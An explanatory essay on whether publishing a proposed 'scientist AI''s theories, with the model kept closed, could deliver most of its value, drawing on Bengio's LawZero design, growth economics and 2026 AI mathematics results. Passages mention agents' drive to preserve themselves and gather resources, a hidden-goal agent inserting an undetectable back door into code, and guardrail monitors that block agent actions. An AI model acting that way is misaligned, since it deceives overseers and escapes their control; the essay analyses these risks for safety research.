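# How Much of a Scientist AI's Value Can Published Theories Deliver?

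## What a scientist AI produces, and what publishing only its theories would mean

A scientist AI is a proposed AI system that has no goals of its own. It explains data with theories and gives probabilities for the answers to questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach a goal. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author and a pioneer of neural networks, founded LawZero in June 2025, a nonprofit that is trying to build the system.

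The worry about agents is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and nobody yet knows how to specify goals that rule this out. Bengio and colleagues split agency into intelligence, the range of actions available, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A scientist AI would have high intelligence, very few possible actions and no preferences. It outputs only probabilities, and each well-posed question has one correct probability given the data. It keeps no memory between questions. The idea is close to older proposals for "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, but a scientist AI bases its answers on explicit theories.

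A scientist AI produces theories and answers to questions. Anyone can read a printed theory, but getting an answer to a new question requires running the model. An organisation that owned a scientist AI could therefore publish its theories and keep the model closed. How much of the benefit would remain depends on how the theories and answers are related, which a small example can show.

### From data to theories to an answer

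A scientist AI has two parts. The *world model* generates theories and weighs them by how well they explain the data. A *theory* is an explicit statement of causes and effects, in words or formulas, that yields predictions. The *inference machine* is a neural network that turns the weighted theories into a probability for the answer to a question.

Suppose people in a farming district begin to fall ill with a liver disease, and there are only two theories of its cause. One is a contaminant in the village well, and the other is a mould in stored grain. Each theory has an initial weight, the *prior*, which halves with every additional bit of information needed to state the theory. The world model multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed cases if that theory were true, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The resulting weights are the *posterior*. The calculation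 below uses invented numbers and assumes that the grain theory is one bit longer than the well theory.

| | Contaminated well | Mould in stored grain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the data | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of the observed cases if the theory is true | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Product | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Posterior weight | 25% | 75% |
| Yearly risk for someone who drinks from the well but eats no stored grain | 40% | 4% |

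A farmer who drinks from the well but eats no stored grain wants to know her risk. Bengio and colleagues call this a *query*, which pairs a question and its context (this farmer, these habits) with a candidate answer (she falls ill within a year). The inference machine returns the probability of the answer given the question. Here it would weight each theory's forecast by that theory's posterior probability, 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4%, and return 13%. The mould theory alone gives 4%, less than a third of that, which is why the design averages over theories instead of picking the most likely one.

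Her question is also a *tailored query*, meaning a question about the asker's own case, often including data only the asker has. For example, a recent blood test could change both the forecasts and the weights.

With two theories and one farmer, the calculation takes one line of arithmetic. Real questions leave most of the relevant facts unstated, and an exact answer would have to add up all the possibilities for those facts under every theory, which quickly becomes too much for any computer. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train the inference machine on cases that the world model generates. Roughly, the world model samples a theory and simulates a district in which it holds, and the network learns to estimate some facts about the district from others. This approach, called *amortized inference*, takes a lot of computing power for training, but training happens once, and each answer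 afterwards takes little. The probabilities it gives are approximate, and they should improve as the *operator*, the organisation that holds the model and decides who may use it, spends more computing power on training. The results of that training are stored in the network, so someone who reads only the theories does not get them.

### The three intended uses

Bengio and colleagues list scientific research first among the uses they foresee. They describe a loop in which the system weighs theories against the data and proposes experiments that would help to tell them apart, people carry out the experiments, and the results become new data. In the farming district, the researchers would learn most by following people who drink from the well and eat no stored grain, because the well theory gives these people ten times the chance of falling ill that the other theory does. If one such person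 falls ill within the year, the weight of the well theory rises from 25% to 77%. If the person stays healthy, it falls to 17%. Following people who do both would teach the researchers much less, since many of them should fall ill under either theory. Choosing an experiment this way requires asking the inference machine how likely each outcome is if a given theory is true, so the research use involves a good deal of questioning before any theory is ready to publish.

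The second use is as a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm an action or answer could do and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the scientist AI forecasts the likely consequences before anything runs. Safety rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to consider several readings of a rule and block an action that is dangerous under even one plausible reading. A second copy of the scientist AI could check the first copy's answers in the same way.

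The remaining use is helping to build safer advanced AI. Researchers would ask the scientist AI whether a superintelligent agent can be made safe and, if so, how. They could ask an existing agent instead, but one with hidden goals might propose code with a back door that no human reviewer would find. The hope is that a system without goals would have no reason to add one.

### The design in 2026

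*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reworks the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The central network, called the Predictor, does the job of the inference machine. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the matter at hand, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. The scaffold, ordinary program code around the two networks, selects which answers to release and applies the guardrail. Because the Explainer proposes statements for a given query, an operator who wanted to publish theories from such a system would first have to ask the questions that elicit them.

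Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out. The first concerns the data. Most text enters as a record that somebody made a claim, and not as a fact, so the system has to explain why people write what they write and gets no credit for imitating them. The second is that training never rewards the system for what its answers bring about in the world. Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound:

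probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of possible starting networks that fit the training objective about equally well. *C* is a cap on the factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share in any such group.

The argument that *R* is tiny rests on how many separate errors a serious harm would require. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge perhaps 100 crucial turns with each of 100 users before the worst outcome occurred. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, which is used here only for illustration. However, nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly, and the paper gives requirements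 but no finished algorithm for turning raw text into records of claims. The result is best read as a conditional argument about a system that LawZero has yet to build.

For the question of publishing, the scope of the proof matters more than its strength. The proof covers harm that the Predictor might do through hidden goals, but not harm from people who misuse an honest Predictor or from agents built on top of one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that came with the paper, contains the same exclusions. An honest Predictor would answer a poisoner's questions truthfully too, so even if LawZero fully succeeded on its own terms, the operator would still have to decide who may use the Predictor.

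LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that the organisation had roughly 40 people and that its immediate aim was to build a tool that attaches to other companies' models. Its managers had not decided what the eventual product would be. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

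Bengio wants to build an agent after the guardrail. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he explained how the predictor could become an agent. A program would query the predictor for the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on the answers. Bengio believes that a modified form of training would extend the mathematical guarantees to the agent. The 2026 paper leaves the safety case for such agents to future work, and LawZero describes the agents as current research. If the plan succeeds, a scientist AI will be able to do more than answer questions, so outsiders will have more to gain from access to it and more capabilities they could misuse.

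No full-scale scientist AI exists. In early 2025 the training methods behind the proposal had worked only for domain-specific theories short enough for a network far smaller than the leading models to generate, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that it remained to be shown how the methods would scale further. LawZero had raised only about $35 million in donations by the time of the interview with Wiblin, while a model at the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Without a full-scale scientist AI, evidence on what published theories can deliver has to come from comparable cases, such as scientific theories that people already use and existing AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins or the effects of gene variants. In these cases too, what people can learn from a published finding may differ from what they can learn by using a tool.

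### What a theories-only release would withhold

In a *theories-only release*, the operator publishes the theories but nobody outside can query the model. For the farming district, the operator would publish a report giving the two candidate causes, the evidence for each, their weights of 25% and 75%, and the resulting risks for people with different habits. A health officer elsewhere could read it and have the grain stores inspected the same day. The farmer could work out her 13% by hand, but only because the example is so small.

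After the operator closes the model to outsiders in this way, its own staff can still ask which experiment to run next, which of a thousand compounds might neutralise the mould toxin, or whether the same mechanism explains an outbreak elsewhere. These are *inside questions*. Their results can still reach everyone, because the operator can test the compound and publish an account of why it works. Some of the inference machine's benefits therefore remain when outsiders cannot use it, such as a cure the operator finds by asking it ten million questions in private.

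Publishing only the theories would lose the answers to *outside questions*, those that people other than the operator would have asked. The operator may not know the farmer exists. It has not seen her blood test, and it may lack the staff or interest to deal with her case. The same is true for a hospital with its own patient records, or a company that will not show its data to anyone.

The three intended uses depend on questions from outsiders to very different degrees. An operator with good laboratories or partners could run much of the research loop itself, although scientists elsewhere could not feed in their unpublished measurements. Work on safer AI might also be done largely in-house, since its main results would be designs and arguments that other developers can read. The guardrail depends most on outside questions, because every action an agent proposes is a new query with its own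 context, and a published theory cannot block an action. The operator could guard its own agents, but under a strict theories-only release LawZero could not offer the guardrail, its first planned product, to any other company.

Some arrangements lie in between. The operator could publish *bulk answers*, a table of answers computed in advance, which helps people whose questions are in it. Or it could offer *mediated access*, in which outsiders can question the model only through the operator, which may screen both the questions and the answers. Both options provide part of what a theories-only release withholds, but with less protection.

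That protection is the reason for closing the model. A person free to ask it anything could ask how to make a weapon, or could run it as an agent with no guardrail by feeding the result of each step back in as the next question. Reading a theory gives such a person less to work with than questioning the model does. But closing the model also gives up whatever good the outside questions would have done, so the question is how much of a scientist AI's benefit requires outside access.

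## The view that most of the value lies in a few discoveries anyone can use

On one view, outsiders need very little access to the model. If most of the benefit of science comes from a few discoveries that anyone can use after reading about them, an operator could make those discoveries in private, publish them and keep the model closed.

### Ideas as goods that everyone can use at once

*Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), by the economist Paul Romer, gives the classic account of why ideas benefit so many people. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sack of grain or an hour of a doctor's time. Instructions for drying grain to prevent mould are *non-rival*, because any number of people can follow them at once. The discoverer pays for the discovery only once. A good is *excludable* if its owner can keep others from using it, which is separate from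 whether it is rival. A patented design is non-rival, but its owner can exclude others until the patent runs out.

Romer drew a consequence for economic growth. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, *X* all the rival inputs such as labour and machines, and *F*(*A*, *X*) the output they yield together. A firm can double its output by building a second factory identical to the first and using the same design in both:

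*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2 × *F*(*A*, *X*)

If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles. The value of an idea therefore grows with the number of people who can use it. A correct account of the mould is worth roughly a thousand times as much to a thousand districts that store their grain the same way as it is to one, and nobody has to pay for the discovery again. But knowing her own risk is worth about the same to a farmer however many other farmers there are.

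However, non-rivalry alone does not favour publishing theories over opening the model. The inference machine is also non-rival, because it is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. Running it does use computing power, which is rival. An operator who closes the model for safety deliberately excludes people from a non-rival good. Published theories can reach everyone because they are non-rival, but we cannot infer from this how much of the value they hold.

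Another equation in Romer's model describes research itself:

new ideas per year = *δ* × *H* × *A*

Here *H* is the skilled labour used in research and *δ* (delta) is a constant measuring how productive that labour is. Every researcher can draw on the whole stock of ideas, even patented ones, because a patent stops people from making a product but not from learning from its design. A theories-only release adds to *A* for everybody, while access to the model would also raise *δ* for outside researchers. If a release enlarges *A* by 5%, everyone's yearly output of new ideas rises by 5%, but a tool that doubled *δ* would double it. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously without a matching rise in economic growth, so the equation probably overstates how much a larger stock of ideas helps later research. Published discoveries would have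 to be very large additions to the stock to account for most of the value.

### Key discoveries in biology

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology sees perhaps one major discovery a year and that together these arguably drive more than 50% of its progress. Most of the essay's examples are techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

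Amodei also thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or faster. One reason is that some of them took a long time. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. A system built to look for explanations in existing data might have suggested the idea much sooner.

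Publishing is attractive because the key discoveries would be few. At ten times the present rate there would be about ten a year, so an operator could write up each one properly and have experts check it for possible misuse before release. No operator could give the same attention to millions of questions from strangers.

The 50% figure is Amodei's own judgement and isn't based on a calculation. Even if it is right, people would not get that share of progress from the discoveries alone, because progress that depends on a discovery can also depend on other work. Genome sequencing drives progress because thousands of laboratories use it on their own samples. They need both the technique and the samples, so one could credit most of the benefit to either. CRISPR is a good example for the case for publishing, because a laboratory can do its own follow-up work from a written method. If the follow-up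 to a theory consists mainly of calculations that only the model can do easily, readers of the theory will get much less from it.

Amodei forecasts more broadly that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He assumes AI systems that do everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments. A scientist AI would only propose experiments, and the operator would have to find people and laboratories to carry them out.

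Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made a similar case in interviews. He pictures knowledge as a tree, in which *root node* problems are those whose solution would open up new branches of research. The standard example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Finding one shape by experiment could take a student a whole doctorate, so Hassabis estimates that AlphaFold's 200 million predictions are worth about a billion years of doctoral work. AlphaFold is good evidence that a single project can serve a whole field, but it is weaker evidence for publishing theories, because biologists received a program and a huge table of predicted shapes, not an explanation of why proteins fold as they do.

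### Microscope AI and STEM AI

If insights matter more than services, a developer could build a model purely to learn from it. Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, calls this *microscope AI*. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah. Developers train a network to predict some body of data, inspect the network to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. The network never acts in the world, and nobody relies on its outputs. Olah contrasts Google Translate, which returns a translated sentence, with an imagined interface that would give users access to all the knowledge of language inside Google Translate.

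A theories-only release would work in much the same way, with the practical advantage that a scientist AI is supposed to write its theories down, whereas the user of a microscope has to extract them from the network. Olah believed that people could do this with enough effort, but that the result might be a gigantic piece of code, comparable to the core of the Linux operating system.

Olah conceded that microscope AI is unlikely to be competitive. A developer who stops to study a model and then acts on the findings will usually fall behind one who lets an agent act directly. Olah therefore put more hope in other uses of the same inspection tools, such as auditing a model before release. Olah thought microscope AI might still work if the field came to value understanding over performance, or if the leading group of developers were far enough ahead to go slowly for a while.

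Hubinger returned to the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which assesses each proposal for safety and competitiveness. Hubinger argued that a microscope AI should cost about as much to train as any other large predictive model, but that its usefulness depends on how good the inspection tools become and on whether people mostly want knowledge or systems that act for them. Hubinger also assessed *STEM AI*, a model trained only on mathematics, science and engineering, with as little information about people as possible. Such a model would be less likely to deceive its users and could be very valuable for new technology, but it would be of little help with work that requires an understanding of people. That limit would matter in medicine, because explaining the liver disease requires knowing who eats what, who visits a doctor, and why some people leave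 their symptoms out of the record.

A published theory that nobody can patent may benefit the whole world and earn its discoverer nothing, so the problem of competitiveness does not mean that the knowledge is worth little. A company that sells agents would have more money for its next model than one that gives away theories, even if the theories did more good. LawZero, which is funded by donations, faces the same difficulty because selling access would bring in income to pay for computing power, but publishing theories would not.

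### Mathematics in 2026

In autumn 2026, mathematicians received something very close to a theories-only release. OpenAI began training an internal model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 problems but did not release the model, saying in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working on a responsible release.

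Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of the problems there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

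A proof from the following month shows in more detail what outsiders can do with such a result. Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than ordinary computers can with any known method, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could also have an exponential advantage on random inputs, which almost never contain a pattern. They measured speed by how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of zeros and ones.

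Earlier work had shown that after *T* looks at the input, the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input's bits, with values between 0 and 1. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is that every such polynomial has at least one influential bit, unless its value hardly varies. More exactly, some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree, however many bits there are.

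The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) illustrates this with a polynomial on four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in *f* when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for the fourth bit, 0.02 for each of the first two and 0.01 for the third. Before any bits are read, *f* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Reading the fourth bit narrows this to between 0.1 and 0.4 if the bit is 0, and between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until *f* hardly varies. If an influential bit always exists, the computer will not need to read many bits, so a quantum computer cannot have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

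PSI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its own research system, running a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), and Lean accepted it. PSI published the paper and the code on November 6. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, studied the proof and published an explanation for other experts within days of the announcement. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but was confident in it because Lean had checked it and human experts had followed it. Anyone can now check the theorem or build on it without the Anthropic model.

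In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which was resolved on November 20. Counterexamples are often easier to state and check than general proofs, but they made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

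A count of mentions measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which may differ from how much its solution is worth. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which matters more. The October release alone covered 90 of those 500, according to Leech and colleagues, so the wave of results looks large by either measure.

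A bigger problem for this view is that a question can rank highly in either ranking only if the whole field already knows about it. OpenAI did not need outsiders to send in the famous conjectures, because they had been in print for years. Neither ranking includes the step a doctoral student is stuck on in her thesis, or the unusual equation an engineer needs to solve. The count shows that a closed model can do a great deal with questions that everyone shares, but it does not measure what answers to people's private questions would have been worth.

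### From a theorem to a treatment

Unlike a proved theorem, a theory of disease can leave much work to be done. Suppose more data had raised the weight of the mould theory from 75% to 99%. Health officers everywhere could clear out the grain stores, and for people not yet ill, the published theory would do nearly all the good the model could do. But people already ill would need a drug. Someone would have to find a compound that neutralises the toxin, work out a dose that a damaged liver can tolerate, run trials, and manufacture the drug. Doctors would then have to adjust the dose for patients who have failing kidneys or take other medicines.

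The operator could do much of this work in-house and publish the results. Choosing the right dose for each patient is harder to do in advance, because the answer depends on that patient's own data. How much this matters depends on the treatment. A vaccine given to everyone at the same dose leaves few questions to answer for each patient, while a cancer drug whose effect depends on the patient's tumour and earlier treatment may leave many.

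A theory of disease also remains open to revision. No program like Lean can certify that mould causes an illness, and next year's cases could cut the theory's weight from 75% to 40%. Someone relying on last year's report would not know about the change. The operator would have to keep updating its theories using new data from hospitals and researchers who could not question the model themselves.

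Amodei partly answers this by arguing that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a benefit. Treatments with large effects can move faster. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. If a few discoveries prove as powerful as Amodei expects, the treatments based on them should reach patients sooner after publication, but people working on those treatments would still have questions for the model in the meantime.

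Mathematics has almost the opposite weakness as a test. Anyone can take up the results, but so far they have had little practical use. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for example, rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts already doubted, and it does not change how anyone builds a quantum computer. Aaronson expected practical uses to follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. The history of mathematics makes that plausible, but most of the value would then come later, from what people do with the ideas.

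### Learning how to find the next result

How much people can do with a published proof depends partly on whether they learn a method from it as well as a fact. Sometimes they do. One of OpenAI's results is a proof that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey had shown that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. The new proof shows that any valid colouring with five colours would lead to another that is regular enough for measure theory, the mathematics of areas and volumes, and then that no such colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that OpenAI's model had searched for a network larger than de Grey's. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle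 the question for all colourings. Anyone who reads the proof can try the same method on other problems.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer similarly reported finding a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. He had used it in only a few places himself and was stunned by how widely it applied.

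Learning from the proofs takes time, though. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, not counting failed attempts, but Henry Wilton, another contributor to the collection, expected that mathematicians would need months to check and absorb the proofs that mattered to him. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on one of the solved problems, told Aaronson that the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, to piece together claims scattered across the text. A reader who can question one AI system may therefore get much more out of another system's published theories. That strengthens the case for publishing, provided the public systems can follow what the closed one has found.

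Readers also learn little from a finished proof about how to choose a promising problem or when to give up on an approach. OpenAI's model tried roughly 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, but the company released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel that OpenAI had consulted, recommended that AI companies publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It also recommended that they explain how they chose the problems and report how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. An operator could publish all of this without opening its model, so part of what readers can't learn from the proofs is missing because OpenAI chose to release so little.

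Even with better records, the operator would have a head start on the next discovery. One of the October results gave a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, an operation that much scientific computing relies on. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method's running time can grow more slowly as the tables get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected this to be nearly as hard to prove as the most famous open problem in computer science. Mathematicians everywhere had been able to read the October paper for seven weeks, but it was the company with the in-house model that produced the proof. Outsiders can still make some of the follow-up discoveries. Leech and colleagues found that another October result, on the distribution of prime numbers, had already led to a follow-up paper outside the release.

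The operator also depends on other people for good problems. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that AI systems are using up the supply of fruitful open problems. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI, so researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising directions. If they stopped, the operator of a closed model would have fewer shared problems to run it on and fewer discoveries to publish.

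AGMAI did not think publishing results made up for a closed model. It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use. OpenAI, which earns money from access, also said it wanted scientists to be able to use the model.

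## The view that most of the value lies in answers to particular questions

Most people who could use a scientist AI are not scientists. A nurse, a grain merchant or a building inspector rarely needs a new theory, but makes many decisions a day that depend on facts about a particular patient, silo or roof. If most of a scientist AI's value lies in helping with such decisions, people who could only read its theories would miss most of that value.

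### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made the economic case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They were answering Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who all expect AI to benefit people mainly through science. Erdil and Barnett accept that new technology is essential to long-run growth. But they think formal research and development (R&D) produces less of that growth than people assume, and that AI will be worth more in ordinary work.

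The estimate starts from labour productivity, the output of an hour's work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) splits growth in labour productivity into three parts: growth from more equipment per worker, growth from more skilled workers, and growth from producing more with the same equipment and skills. The last part is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which includes most of the effect of discoveries. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year and TFP by about 0.8%.

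The BLS attributes 0.2 percentage points of the yearly TFP growth to research that private firms paid for. For public research, Erdil and Barnett used an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, which adds another 0.2 points:

(0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ÷ 1.9 = 0.4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21%

Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Extra equipment and other capital account for about half, and Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques.

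They also compare these shares with spending. The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, the same ratio as their contributions to growth, 50% and 10%. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. An AI system that can do both kinds of work should therefore add more by doing ordinary jobs.

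### What the estimate leaves out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 0.2 points for private research covers only what other firms gain from it. If a company develops a drug, for example, the figure includes what competitors gain by learning from the drug and building on it, but not what the company earns by selling it. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), the agency warns that the total effect also has to include the company's own gain.

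Two sources give rough figures for the missing part. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) cites an estimate that counting R&D as investment would add 0.20 points a year to economic growth. A newer BLS index, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, measures what firms' own research capital adds to labour productivity. It rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, or about 0.11 points a year. Adding either figure raises the share of research to between 27% and 32%.

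The omission also makes the comparison with spending unreliable. Firms set their research budgets by what they expect to earn, but the 10% that Erdil and Barnett attribute to private research is the part that goes to other firms, so the two ratios could easily match by chance.

Growth accounting also understates the contribution of research because it credits gains to their most immediate cause. According to the BLS note, when technical progress makes better equipment possible, the whole gain is attributed to investment in equipment. The standard theory of growth, in which firms add capital until it grows as fast as output, allows a rough correction. If labour's share of output is 0.6, each point of TFP growth then raises labour productivity by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 points. The 0.4 points from research become 0.67, which is 35% of the total.

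By contrast, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate of the share of TFP growth due to government research from a quarter to a fifth in the December 2025 version of their paper.

| What the calculation counts | Points of growth a year | Share of 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original estimate | 0.40 | 21% |
| The same with the revised figure for government research | 0.36 | 19% |
| The original plus firms' own gains from their research | 0.51 to 0.60 | 27% to 32% |
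| The original plus the extra investment that research leads to | 0.67 | 35% |

None of these figures is close to half, so the basic claim about past growth is fairly well supported, but it is weaker as a forecast. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on nondefence government research at 140% to 210% and conclude that the government spends far too little on it. If they are right, research contributed little partly because so little was done, and a large increase might contribute a lot. Erdil and Barnett themselves think AI used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

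Critics have also objected that output is the wrong measure. Curing a retired farmer's liver disease is enormously valuable to her, but it adds almost nothing to output and may even lower it, because she stops paying for treatment. Using what people will pay to lower their risk of death, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that gains in American life expectancy since 1970 had been worth about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of GDP.

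This is a good reason not to judge medicine by its effect on GDP, but it doesn't favour theories over answers. An early diagnosis is just as valuable to the same farmer and just as hard to detect in the output figures. The objection is a reason to give medicine more weight, but it doesn't show how much of medicine's value comes from discoveries.

Another dispute is over which work AI will take over first. Erdil and Barnett expect it to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, because research involves so much besides reasoning. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and planning studies, they judged that only six required reasoning alone. Critics replied that AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job, and that research tolerates mistakes better than most work, since one excellent idea makes up for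 many bad ones. The autumn's results in mathematics support the critics for a field that consists almost entirely of reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about the study of a liver disease, where somebody has to collect the blood and follow the patients.

### From AI that works to AI that answers

Erdil and Barnett are discussing AI systems that do jobs, while a scientist AI would only answer questions. It could tell a grain merchant which silo is most likely to turn mouldy, but the merchant would still have to empty it. Bengio conceded this difficulty when he told Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents.

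On Erdil and Barnett's figures, a 1% increase in research raises output by 0.12%, so doubling all research would eventually raise it by about 9%. To match that, answers to particular questions would have to make the average worker about 15% more effective. Erdil and Barnett also give a higher figure for research, 0.3%, which assumes that research causes all TFP growth. With that figure, the average worker would have to become 41% more effective. These ratios describe small changes, so applying them to a doubling gives only a rough guide. A 15% gain seems possible from an assistant that people consult all day, but 41% seems a lot to expect from a system that leaves all the physical work to them. A scientist AI might also do much more than double research, and answers would then have to achieve even more to match it.

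A scientist AI could provide more of the value of ordinary work in two ways. It could serve as a guardrail that lets companies use agents for jobs that would otherwise be too risky, and some of the value of those jobs would then depend on the guardrail. And if LawZero succeeds in turning the predictor into an agent, Erdil and Barnett's argument would apply almost in full. Both uses would require running the model constantly, so people who only read its published theories would not get this value.

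However, we can't treat research's share of growth as the share that published theories could deliver. Part of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to sources other than research comes from the spread of known techniques, and published theories spread very well. The stronger part of their argument here is that useful decisions are made throughout the economy, mostly outside laboratories.

### Facts that only the asker has

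The economist Friedrich Hayek explained why this scattering matters in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was arguing against central planning, in which one authority collects all the relevant facts and works out what everyone should produce. Many of those facts concern a particular time and place. For example, a shipper may make a living from knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. By the time a planner had gathered such facts, the ships would have left, and the planner's statistics would omit the details that made the facts useful.

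In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the cost of moving it to a given place in a form that a given person there can use. The same information can be sticky for one person and not for another. The result of the farmer's blood test costs almost nothing to send to a doctor. But the farmer may also know that rain gets into one corner of her grain store, that she always fills her own sacks from that corner, and that her cousin fell ill after a wet spring. This would cost more to pass on, because she has never written it down and doesn't know that it matters.

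Von Hippel concluded that people tend to solve a problem where the stickiest information is. If two places have sticky information, the work may go back and forth between them. For example, a doctor asks about the grain, the farmer mentions the leak, and the doctor asks which sacks she used. With access to the model, the farmer or her doctor could have this exchange with the inference machine and add facts as they turned out to matter. If the operator released only theories, it would have to guess the farmer's side of the exchange in advance.

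That is rarely possible. If her risk depends on 20 facts that can each be true or false, there are more than a million cases to cover, and with 40 facts there are more than a trillion. Most of these cases will never occur, but the operator doesn't know which ones will. It also can't anticipate questions that arise from events after publication, such as a flood or a new pesticide. Bulk answers can serve the many people who ask the same things, but people with unusual cases, who have the most to gain from a tailored answer, are the least likely to find their case in the table.

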